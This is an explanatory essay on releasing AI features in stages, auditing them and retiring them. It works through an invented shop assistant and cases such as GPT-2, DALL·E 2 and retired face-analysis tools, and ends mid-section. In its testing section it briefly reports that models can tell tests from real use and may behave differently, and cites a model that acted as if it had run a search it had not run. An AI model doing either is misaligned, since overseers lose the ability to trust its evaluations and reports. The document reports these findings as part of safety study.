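# Staged release, continuous audit and retirement of AI features

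## The stages of a release and what each is for

Staged release means giving an AI model or feature to successively larger groups of people, and deciding before each expansion whether to go ahead. A feature is something a product uses an AI model to do for its users, such as summarising a meeting or suggesting a reply to an email. Software companies released updates in stages long before they had language models, so that a faulty update would not affect every user at once. AI products have a further reason to do so, because nobody can predict what a model will write to a customer by reading its code. After release, a feature needs checking for as long as people use it, and at some point somebody has to decide whether to withdraw it.

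In an invented example, an online furniture shop has 5,000 email conversations a day with customers, who wait nine hours on average for an answer. The shop wants an assistant that drafts replies and later sends them without staff reading each one. It could release the assistant in the following stages.

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Who decides | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Is there a problem worth solving, and how would anyone know it was solved? | Today's waiting times and repeat complaints | Head of customer service, with engineers and a lawyer | The shop rewrites or drops the idea |
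| Tests | Does the assistant handle known cases? | Results on old messages and on hostile ones | Lead engineer | Repair, then new tests |
| Shadow deployment | Does it cope with today's messages? | Its unsent drafts beside the replies staff wrote | Lead engineer and senior support staff | Back to tests |
| Pilot | What happens with real customers? | Staff corrections, rejected drafts, complaints | Head of customer service | Staff answer by hand again |
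| Canary release | Does the new version break anything? | Errors, delays and complaints against the old version | Engineer on duty, or an automatic rule | Rollback |
| A/B test | Does it serve its purpose better than the old way? | The measure from the proposal, in two random groups | Product manager | No general release |
| Review and general release | Is all of this enough? | Everything above, with the unsolved problems | A group with members who did not build it | The release waits or stops |
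| Continuous audit | Does it still work, safely and to its purpose? | Fresh measurements, sampled conversations | A named owner outside the building team | Repair, rollback or a proposal to retire |
| Retirement | Should it end, and how will customers manage? | Audit results, costs, who depends on it | Whoever approved the purpose | Longer notice, or a replacement first |

A gate is a decision point between one stage and the next, where a release goes forward, waits or stops according to stated evidence. For the most capable models, a gate may also depend on a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on the tests and protections such models need. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections.

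### The feature and the model under it

The shop rents its language model from an AI company. The assistant is that model plus a set of standing instructions, access to the order database, filters that block certain replies, and a rule for passing hard cases to a person. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) treats a system's behaviour as a function of its code, data, model, prompts and running environment together. A change to any of them can change what customers get.

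In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes, none of which affected the API that outside developers use to reach the same models. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Human and automated code review, several layers of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. Weeks of internal testing also found no problem with the instruction, and only a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic had undone all three changes by April 20 and promised more gradual rollouts.

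When the AI company replaces its model, every feature built on that model can change, including the furniture assistant, even if nobody at the shop has changed any code. Each feature therefore has to go through at least some of the gates again.

### A purpose that somebody can check

The shop proposes that the assistant should answer routine questions about orders within an hour, and that the share of customers who have to write again about the same problem should not rise above today's 12%. The assistant must also never promise a refund that the shop does not owe. A vaguer proposal, such as "Improve customer service with AI", would be useless because no result could count against it.

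Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, call such a statement a value hypothesis. They based their framework on workshops and interviews with Swedish companies, public agencies and research institutes. Under the framework, a team states the intended outcome, the early signs it can measure and the limits that must hold, and designs the measurements before building the feature. The team uses thresholds fixed in advance to decide whether to move from trial version to first product and then to rollout. It checks the value again after release, when the evidence is best. The framework distils experience but doesn't compare organisations that work this way with those that don't, so the case for it rests mostly on the argument, which is good.

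The argument for choosing a measure in advance is strongest late in a feature's life. After two years the assistant will have customers who like it and staff whose jobs centre on it, and someone will always be able to find a metric that went up. A measure chosen before anyone had a stake in the result is much harder to dismiss. It is also sensible to write down at the proposal stage what result would lead to withdrawal, when agreeing to it is easy.

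### Why passing the tests is not enough

The engineers now run the assistant on old messages with known good answers and on messages designed to make it fail. Alenezi defines the gate at this stage exactly. A team picks an evaluation set, some measures and a threshold for each measure. The gate is statistically sound at level δ if the chance of accepting a system whose true performance falls short is at most δ. A pass is therefore an estimate from a sample, with a margin of error, and applies only to the situations the sample represents.

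*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 engineers who kept machine-learning models running in products such as chatbots, self-driving cars and banking systems. The title paraphrases an engineer at a large cloud-computing company. The researchers had expected evaluation and deployment to be easy to automate, but they found that engineers read the results personally and supervised each promotion from one stage to the next, even where retraining was automatic. Ten of the 18 described staged releases, usually with one to four stages, under various names.

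The engineers' reasons were practical. Some had discovered only after deployment that a model had been trained on information it would not have in use. One, in finance, waited at least two weeks to learn whether live predictions had been right. Engineers kept adding live failures to their test sets, which helps with the next release but not the customers who have already met those failures. Mature teams also agreed on a product measure with their business colleagues before the first deployment, and promoted only changes that improved it. The interviews date from 2021 and 2022, before most products included a large language model, and a sample of 18 people, recruited partly through professional contacts, can't establish how common any of these practices is. But a system that can write anything is surely harder to test before release than one that ranks advertisements.

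A language model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

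The study's remedy is to take the openings of real past conversations and have the unreleased model write the next reply. In categories where both this method and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts applied, and where the rate of misbehaviour later changed by half or more, this method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Its estimate of the rate itself could still be far off. For one fault, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

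### Shadow deployment and the pilot

In shadow deployment, the assistant receives messages as they arrive and drafts replies, but none are sent. Staff answer as before, and engineers compare their replies with the assistant's. An earlier version of the interview study, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), records teams using this stage to drop ideas that would fail later and to persuade sceptical colleagues of ideas that would work. Because customers never see the drafts, the drafts can't harm them, but engineers also can't learn whether a reply would anger a customer or prompt a follow-up question that the assistant handles badly.

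For that the shop needs a pilot, use by a small group of real users under close watch. Some companies start with internal deployment, use inside the company that built the system. Others stop at limited release, meaning access for vetted users only. The shop picks customers with questions about deliveries and adds human supervision: a member of staff approves or corrects each draft before it goes out. (Companies try out agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, in much the same way.)

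One engineer in the Shankar study had launched a very similar feature, a customer-support chatbot for a financial technology firm. The team increased the chatbot's share of traffic very slowly and monitored its replies. When a reply looked odd, a product colleague would ask for a new filter. One filter caught mentions of times of day, because the model would give customers made-up opening hours.

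A supervised pilot measures the combined performance of the assistant and its supervisors. If staff correct one draft in twenty without reporting it, customers see none of those errors, and the results will overstate how well the assistant would perform if it sent its own replies. Sending without approval is in effect a different feature and should have its own pilot.

### The arithmetic of a small pilot

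Suppose the assistant does something seriously harmful, such as sending one customer's address to another, once in 10,000 conversations. The shop runs a pilot of 1,000 conversations. Each has a 0.9999 probability of being harmless, so the probability that all of them are harmless is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905. About 90% of the time, the team would report a clean pilot without having seen the problem.

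If the harm occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations on average, the shop needs just under 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case (0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999). If the assistant handles 5% of the shop's traffic, or 250 conversations a day, that takes 120 days. At full release it takes six days, and the harm then occurs every other day on average.

The same sum run backwards tells the shop what a clean pilot is worth. Let p be the unknown rate of harm, and suppose n conversations passed without any. The largest p still reasonably compatible with that result is the one at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

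(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which says that if no events occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n. Drug researchers use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. For the shop's 1,000 clean conversations, the bound is 3 in 1,000, so the pilot would not have ruled out a true rate thirty times the one in the example.

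Under the rule, a pilot of 30,000 conversations with no harm is still consistent with a harm rate as high as 1 in 10,000. For a chatbot with 300 million users who each hold one conversation a day, that rate would mean 30,000 harmed users daily. A million conversations with no harm would still allow for up to 900 a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the company would need 900 million conversations without a single case, which is three days of its entire traffic after full release.

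Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the pilot group resembles later users, that conversations are independent and that somebody notices every harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical studies, recommends checking any report of "zero events" for how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed and for how long. If the shop's staff recognise only half the harmful replies, the number of conversations needed rises from 30,000 to 60,000. A harm that builds up over months of use will not appear in a two-week pilot of any size.

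Williams and colleagues also had to allow for imperfect detection. With about 700,000 sampled conversations, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.4 per 100,000. Their threshold for a new kind of misbehaviour was about 3 per 100,000, nearly seven times higher, because they assumed that an audit would reliably detect only what occurred at least ten times and allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. They also point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million.

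*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution to the problem, based on the fact that risk differs between requests. If request i produces a harmful answer with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and the few riskiest requests often contribute most of it. Many requests that look safe on one try have a small pᵢ above zero, which researchers can estimate by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give a particular one. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way with the number of requests, so researchers can use a small test to forecast the risk in a larger deployment. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts help researchers decide where to look,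 but a tenfold error in either direction is large when the harm is serious, and the method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same source.

### Canary release, A/B test and rollback

Some faults will reach customers whatever the shop does, so the next stages limit how many customers they affect. A canary release sends a small share of real traffic to the new version and compares it with the old one, called the control. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of the requests it receives. If it gets only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail instead of 20%.

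Google advises against comparing the whole service before and after a change, because other things change in the meantime. Anthropic's experience shows why a control matters. It found the early complaints about Claude Code hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the same difficulty earlier, in August 2025, when infrastructure faults degraded Claude's answers. A canary works best on faults that a computer can count, such as crashes and delays, and would record a fluent, polite but wrong reply about a sofa as a success unless somebody read it.

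An A/B test uses a similar setup to decide whether the feature is worth having. The shop assigns customers at random to the assistant or to staff and compares the share who write again about the same problem. By the usual standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), it needs about 4,400 conversations in each group to detect a rise from 12% to 14%. That takes less than two days of traffic, plus the wait to see who writes again. To detect a doubling of the rare harm, from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the shop would need about 235,000 conversations in each group, or three months of all its traffic. An A/B test is good at detecting common effects but very unlikely to detect rare ones, so a feature can do very well in its test while leaking addresses.

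If the canary or a later check goes badly, the shop performs a rollback, which returns users to the previous version, as OpenAI did with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. This works only while a previous version exists. Several of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed kept an older or simpler model ready to fall back on. The furniture shop falls back on its support staff, so if management has dismissed half of them because of the pilot's results, the shop can't fully roll back. A rollback also doesn't undo messages already sent, so a customer who was promised a refund in writing still has that promise.

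### Audit and retirement

Continuous audit follows general release and consists of repeated checks of whether the feature still works, is safe and serves its stated purpose. It would be necessary even if nobody updated anything. In Alenezi's terms, a system that met its thresholds at one date can fall outside them later because the world has changed. For example, if the shop starts selling garden furniture or changes its returns policy, answers that used to be right can become wrong. Automatic alarms are of limited help. One engineer in the Shankar study said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and teams that received too many began to silence them. This is why the table includes a human reader of sampled conversations and a named owner.

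Retirement is the planned and lasting withdrawal of a feature or a model. An engineer on duty can order a rollback, which quickly gives users back what they had last week. Retirement takes away something users have built habits around, so it needs notice, a substitute and a decision by someone senior enough to handle the complaints. It may have nothing to do with a fault. If the AI company withdraws the underlying model, the shop has to move its assistant to another model or end it. Parts of a feature can be just as hard to remove as the whole. The same engineer reported that old filters stayed in place even after the models had improved, because removing them might break something.

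Suppose in its third year the assistant answers within minutes and customers rate it highly, but 15% of them have to write again about the same problem. The assistant is failing at the purpose stated in the proposal, so the shop has grounds to repair or retire it. If the proposal had said only "improve customer service with AI", the shop would probably judge the assistant a success because of its high ratings.

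## Language models released in stages (2019–2022)

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. AI researchers at the time usually published their models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, so that anyone could run the models. OpenAI published only a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed the misuses that OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and mass-produced abuse, spam and phishing messages.

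OpenAI did not yet have a plan to release the model in stages. It called its decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, it adopted what it called a staged release and began publishing larger versions one at a time. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's grounds for going ahead |
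|---|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | 8% | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Less open to misuse than the full model, and many others could already build one like it |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Three months of research with partners and outside experts |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | 100% | Hardly more convincing than the previous version, and no strong evidence of misuse |

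In its early announcements, OpenAI gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Unlike the furniture shop, which would open one assistant to more and more customers, OpenAI released increasingly large models to everyone. From May, however, selected partners in AI and security research could study the two largest versions, including the full model, before their public release.

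### What the partners found

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, named four partner institutions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by extremists, and the University of Oregon studied bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on their own texts).

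By November the Middlebury researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. If 1% of a million posts on a website were machine-written, and the detector also cleared 95% of human posts, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. About 84% of the flagged posts would therefore be human-written. With 99.9% accuracy on both kinds of post, that share would fall to 9%. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, and it concluded that software would have to work alongside human judgement and information about where a text came from.

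In August, Cornell research comparing the model's output with the New York Times made OpenAI more cautious about releasing language models. In November, a new Cornell survey that scored credibility out of ten made it more willing. The full model scored 6.91, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07, and OpenAI reasoned that the full model added little to the August version. That reasoning is fair, but it takes the August release for granted. If each decision compares a model only with the one already released, a company can end up releasing, through a series of small steps, a model it would have refused to release in one step.

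OpenAI's finding of no strong evidence of misuse is weaker than the clean pilot in the shop example. The shop knows that it watched 1,000 conversations, but OpenAI could not count what people wrote with copies on their own computers, so the rule of three gives no bound on the rate of misuse. OpenAI did acknowledge that it could not be aware of every threat.

### The dispute over danger and copying

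The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of the teaching and research group fast.ai wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academic language researchers had reacted largely negatively. He reported that many thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for publicity.

Hugh Zhang made a more careful case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict access to the destructive kind but can largely disarm the deceptive kind by making it widely known, because people who know about Photoshop no longer trust every photograph. Zhang also thought GPT-2 was too incoherent to be dangerous. In the story OpenAI used to showcase the model, a newly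 discovered unicorn has a single horn in one phrase and four in the next. He added that secrecy kept other researchers from checking the result or building on it. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

Zhang's comparison with Photoshop has two weaknesses. Knowing that software can write fake reviews doesn't tell a shopper which reviews are fake, and spam makes money through volume even if almost nobody believes it. He also had to correct his article, because he had linked to the wrong page of samples and GPT-2's unselected output was much closer in quality to the showcased samples than he had thought. But he was right to complain about the missing end date. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published in The Gradient, disputed the assumption behind much of the criticism, that access to AI is always good.

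The other objection was that somebody would soon copy the model anyway. OpenAI had conceded in February that some researchers could do so, but argued that withholding the weights would initially limit how many organisations could publish such a model and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

Staged release delayed public access to a model like the full GPT-2 by about six months. In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling trained their own version and published it. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being difficult to copy, and that it wasn't. More than five other groups had told OpenAI privately that they had replicated GPT-2. Another student reported in *Addendum* that a model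 built to nearly the same design performed significantly worse. Several organisations, including the Allen Institute for AI and the start-up AI21 Labs, followed OpenAI's example and held back their own largest models.

The delay was short, and its last stretch protected hardly anyone because other developers had published larger models before November. OpenAI wrote that it was finishing its original plan so that the field would have a complete test case. Five years later, the programmer Simon Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. He was discussing an essay by Jack Clark, who had been at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. Willison concluded from the essay that someone can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

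### Keeping the model on the company's servers

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3, its next model. It kept the model on servers it controlled and, from June 2020, offered access through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive an answer. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the fees would pay for research, small companies could not run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse, which it could not do once people had their own copies.

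OpenAI first gave access to a private test group. Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI reviewed who would use it, how risky it was and how the customer would prevent misuse. The reviewers worried most about open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text of any kind. Approval was more likely if the customer limited the length of answers or the range of topics, or had a person check the output. OpenAI cut off applications that it found caused harm, such as harassment or spam.

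Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement and set out a theory of it in *Structured Access*. Under structured access, the developer lets people use a model but doesn't give them enough information to rebuild or alter it. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting around the use controls by changing the model or making their own. For example, a filter inside a downloaded model is of little use if the user can remove it with further training.

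The theory also explains the problem with GPT-2's staged release. OpenAI hoped that smaller models would be less dangerous, but a smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless uses. Shevlane therefore classes GPT-2 as selective disclosure rather than structured access. He argues that selective disclosure suits facts, such as a medical record, but fails for tools, because the knowledge needed to use a tool well is also enough to misuse it. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive, but users could complete it with substitute code found online.

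One criticism of structured access is that it lets a company decide who may do what with a model when it has a financial interest in the decision. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing the weights doesn't spread that power either, because it leaves each person free to use the model but gives them no say in how others use it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) addresses part of the problem by recommending independent audits during a staged release and a neutral board to choose the early users, so that auditors need not fear losing access if they report something unflattering. OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2 and its own early customers for GPT-3.

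Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the release of GPT-2, later arranged the release options into six ordered levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The last column of the table below applies Shevlane's point about withdrawal to each level.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | There is nothing to withdraw |
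| Gradual or staged | More over time | GPT-2 | Depends on what each stage hands over |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Midjourney | Yes |
| API | Use from their own software | GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | BLOOM | No |

More open release lets outsiders examine a system more thoroughly but gives the developer less control over its use. The staged level fits a little awkwardly, since it describes a schedule and the other levels describe what people receive. A company can stage a hosted product as easily as a download, but the choice between them matters a great deal for withdrawal. Solaiman found that large companies had closed off more of their language models since GPT-2. Staged release and structured access meanwhile became ordinary advice, and *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose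 AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the standard ways to reduce a model's risks.

### DALL·E 2 opens in steps

In April 2022 OpenAI gave about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people access to DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. This release was much more like the furniture shop's than GPT-2's was, because OpenAI offered one system to a growing group of users and could watch what they did.

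By May 18 the early users had made over 3 million images. Automatic checks and other reports had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations (Jang, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). That is at most 150 confirmed violations per million images downloaded or shared. OpenAI then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list, and on July 20 it began inviting a million (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). It dropped the waiting list in September, when DALL·E had over 1.5 million users making 2 million images a day (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). By early November, when developers could build the system into their own products, it had more than 3 million users making over 4 million images a day (OpenAI, *DALL·E API now available in public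 beta*, 2022).

OpenAI used the preview to change DALL·E 2. It had asked early users not to share realistic images of faces. By July the system rejected uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and its filters for violent and sexual images were more accurate. Early users had also flagged biased images, which helped OpenAI develop and check a new technique for prompts that mention neither race nor gender, such as "firefighter". *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that, in OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

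OpenAI expanded access in very uneven steps. It admitted up to 1,000 people a week for nine weeks, at most 9,000 in all, and then invited about a hundred times as many. At the preview's maximum rate of violations, 2 million shared images a day would include up to 300 violations, so in a day and a half the public could produce as many as the early users had in the first 3 million images. The true rate could have been lower, because the filters had improved, or higher, because OpenAI had not selected the new users for trustworthiness and the count excluded violations that nobody flagged.

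OpenAI published figures at each step but never said what figure would have made it stop. It wrote in May that it hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence in its safety system, which left the decision to its own judgment. Companies began writing down firmer conditions in their safety frameworks in 2023.

### The case for learning from real use, and who bears the cost

OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* bases it on the view that AI develops gradually. If each system is somewhat more capable than the one before, a laboratory can learn how to make the next one safe by watching people use the current one, and society has time to adjust. If a dangerous system arrived suddenly after years of weak ones, a laboratory could prepare only by treating the weak systems as dangerous. The document attributes OpenAI's initial withholding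 of GPT-2 to this second view and describes it as more cautious than the model's apparent power warranted.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting GPT-2's history in a concerning way, though he praised most of the document (Fortune, 2025). The release record supports his criticism. OpenAI released a small GPT-2 on the first day, then released larger versions as it learned more and published findings along the way, which amounts to iterative deployment.

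The best evidence for the argument comes from GPT-3. OpenAI had expected people to use it for political disinformation, and had built its rules and monitoring around that. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people or groups attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot with longer answers showed that the limits had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts were the greater risk. A laboratory that tested only for the misuse it feared would have missed this. This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't show that the company needed so many customers to discover these problems, but it is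 hard to see how OpenAI would have learned about the medical spam from its own staff.

There is less evidence that society adapts. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* argues that people join the debate about AI more effectively once they have used AI themselves. This is plausible but hard to measure.

The objection is that the public becomes the test group. A week after GPT-4's release in March 2023, Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do, and that everyone would discover its abilities and possible harms together over the coming years. Willison's *4 items tagged "jackclark"* includes the remark beside a complaint about the alternative, in which companies lock remarkable systems in data centres and let only small internal groups experiment with them.

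People who join a waiting list know that they are trying something new, but someone who receives spam for a fake medicine never signed up, can't withdraw and may never learn that an AI model was involved. Participants in a drug trial have to give consent, and trials often have an independent board that can stop them. The releases of GPT-3 and DALL·E 2 had no comparable board. This objection doesn't rule out iterative deployment, because a company that waits for perfect tests will never release anything, but it is a reason not to involve a million people when a company could learn the same thing from a thousand.

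A company can learn some of this from its own employees. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, during which the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then let a limited group back in. A company can also learn from vetted outsiders, and AI companies relied on them heavily in the limited releases of 2026.

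### Published weights cannot be recalled

Staged release relies on the company being able to act on what it learns. If the model runs on its own servers, the company can tighten a filter, block a customer or restore the previous version. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of these things to copies that people have already downloaded. According to Shevlane, information is so hard to control because the giver can't take it back and the recipient can pass it on. The company can remove the files from its website or forbid certain uses in a licence, but neither measure deletes existing copies.

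Releasing weights to a small group first is risky because someone can leak them. In August 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release, as Solaiman recounts, and the remaining stages then served little purpose.

OpenAI faced the problem again in 2025, when it prepared its first downloadable language model since GPT-2. It had already delayed the release from June to later in the summer. In July, days before the new date, chief executive Sam Altman postponed it indefinitely for more safety tests, explaining that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. With an ordinary ChatGPT update, the company could have released the model to a few users first and watched for problems.

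Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss could fine-tune it, so testing only the original model would not have been enough. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger of its two versions to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, to see what a determined attacker might achieve. Even then, it stayed below the level that OpenAI's safety framework classes as high capability. OpenAI published the weights of both versions on August 5, 2025.

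## AI features withdrawn because they failed or did harm (2021–2024)

A company can switch off an AI feature that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall model weights it has published. Between 2021 and 2024, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google each switched off a feature that people were using, and each gave a different reason.

### Face recognition on Facebook

Facebook began automatically identifying users in photos in 2010, according to AI Business' *Facebook to shut down primary facial recognition system* (2021). It stored a template, a numerical description of the face, for each user who took part, and compared new photos with these templates. The system notified people when they appeared in somebody else's photo, suggested whom to tag, and added names to the automatic image descriptions that blind users rely on.

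On November 2, 2021, Facebook's newly renamed parent company, Meta, announced that it would shut down Facebook's face recognition system. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021), Meta's vice-president for AI, cited growing public concern about the technology and the lack of clear rules from regulators. He did not suggest that the system worked badly. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in, about 640 million people according to DW's *Facebook to end its facial recognition system*.

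Outside pressure on Facebook's facial recognition system built up over years. DW reports that in 2019, following a lawsuit in Illinois, Facebook stopped suggesting friends to tag, though Pesenti's post shows that users could still turn suggestions on until the shutdown. Thorbecke (2021), in *Facebook to shut down facial recognition system*, described mounting pressure from privacy groups. The system ran for about 11 years.

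Meta promised to remove the system within weeks and delete the templates of more than a billion people. Pesenti acknowledged that this would make image descriptions less useful to blind users, because the descriptions had named people in about 4% of photos and would now only count them.

Meta kept the technology, however. Tsai (2021), in *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition*, quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford as saying that Facebook was deleting the face scans but keeping DeepFace, its recognition model. Pesenti also reserved face recognition for narrower purposes, such as letting people back into locked accounts. Meta now uses it to find scam advertisements that misuse the faces of public figures, according to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams*. Deleting the templates was a sacrifice, but a company that keeps the model can make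 new ones.

### Emotion recognition at Microsoft

Azure Face is a Microsoft service that other companies build into their software. Given a photo of a face, it could estimate the person's emotional state, age and gender, and report whether they were smiling or wearing makeup. In June 2022 Microsoft (2022) announced that it would retire all these functions.

Experts inside and outside the company objected to emotion recognition on scientific grounds. They pointed out that researchers don't agree on what "emotions" are, and that the link between expression and feeling doesn't hold reliably across regions, groups and uses. This is worse than a high error rate, because nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing the right answers. If those answers come from people who looked at the same photos, a high score means that the software agrees with them about how a face looks. The person in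 the photo may feel something else, and more training data of that sort would not reveal it.

For age, gender and the other attributes, Microsoft was more worried about misuse. Its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* warned that customers could use these estimates to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

Microsoft made the decision by applying a written internal rule to a product it was already selling. A group of researchers, engineers and policy experts had spent a year on the second version of the company's Responsible AI Standard, which requires a system to be "fit for purpose", meaning a suitable solution to the problem it is supposed to solve. Hill (2022) reported in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'* that activists and academics had been raising doubts about such tools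 for years.

Microsoft closed the feature to new customers on June 21, 2022, and gave existing customers until June 30, 2023. The year's notice gave businesses time to rewrite their software, but it also exposed the people whose faces they scanned to another year of judgements that Microsoft no longer endorsed.

Microsoft kept the retired Azure Face functions for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that the retirement covered only Azure Face, and that Microsoft promised no more than careful analysis for other systems that infer emotions.

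### OpenAI's detector of AI-written text

On January 31, 2023, OpenAI released a free tool that judged whether a text was written by a language model. OpenAI said the tool was meant to help counter false claims that a person had written AI-generated text, for example in disinformation campaigns or students' essays (*New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, 2023). On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it flagged 26% of the machine-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones as AI-written.

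Suppose a teacher runs a pile of essays through it, and a share p of them is machine-written. The tool correctly flags 0.26p of the pile and wrongly flags 0.09(1 − p). The correct flags outnumber the wrong ones only if

0.26p > 0.09(1 − p), so p > 0.09 / 0.35 ≈ 0.26.

A flagged essay was more likely to be a student's own work unless more than a quarter of the essays were machine-written. The tool also missed 74% of the machine-written texts, so an essay's passing was weak evidence that a student had written it. The tool was very unreliable below 1,000 characters but did better on longer texts, so real essays may have been easier for it than OpenAI's test set.

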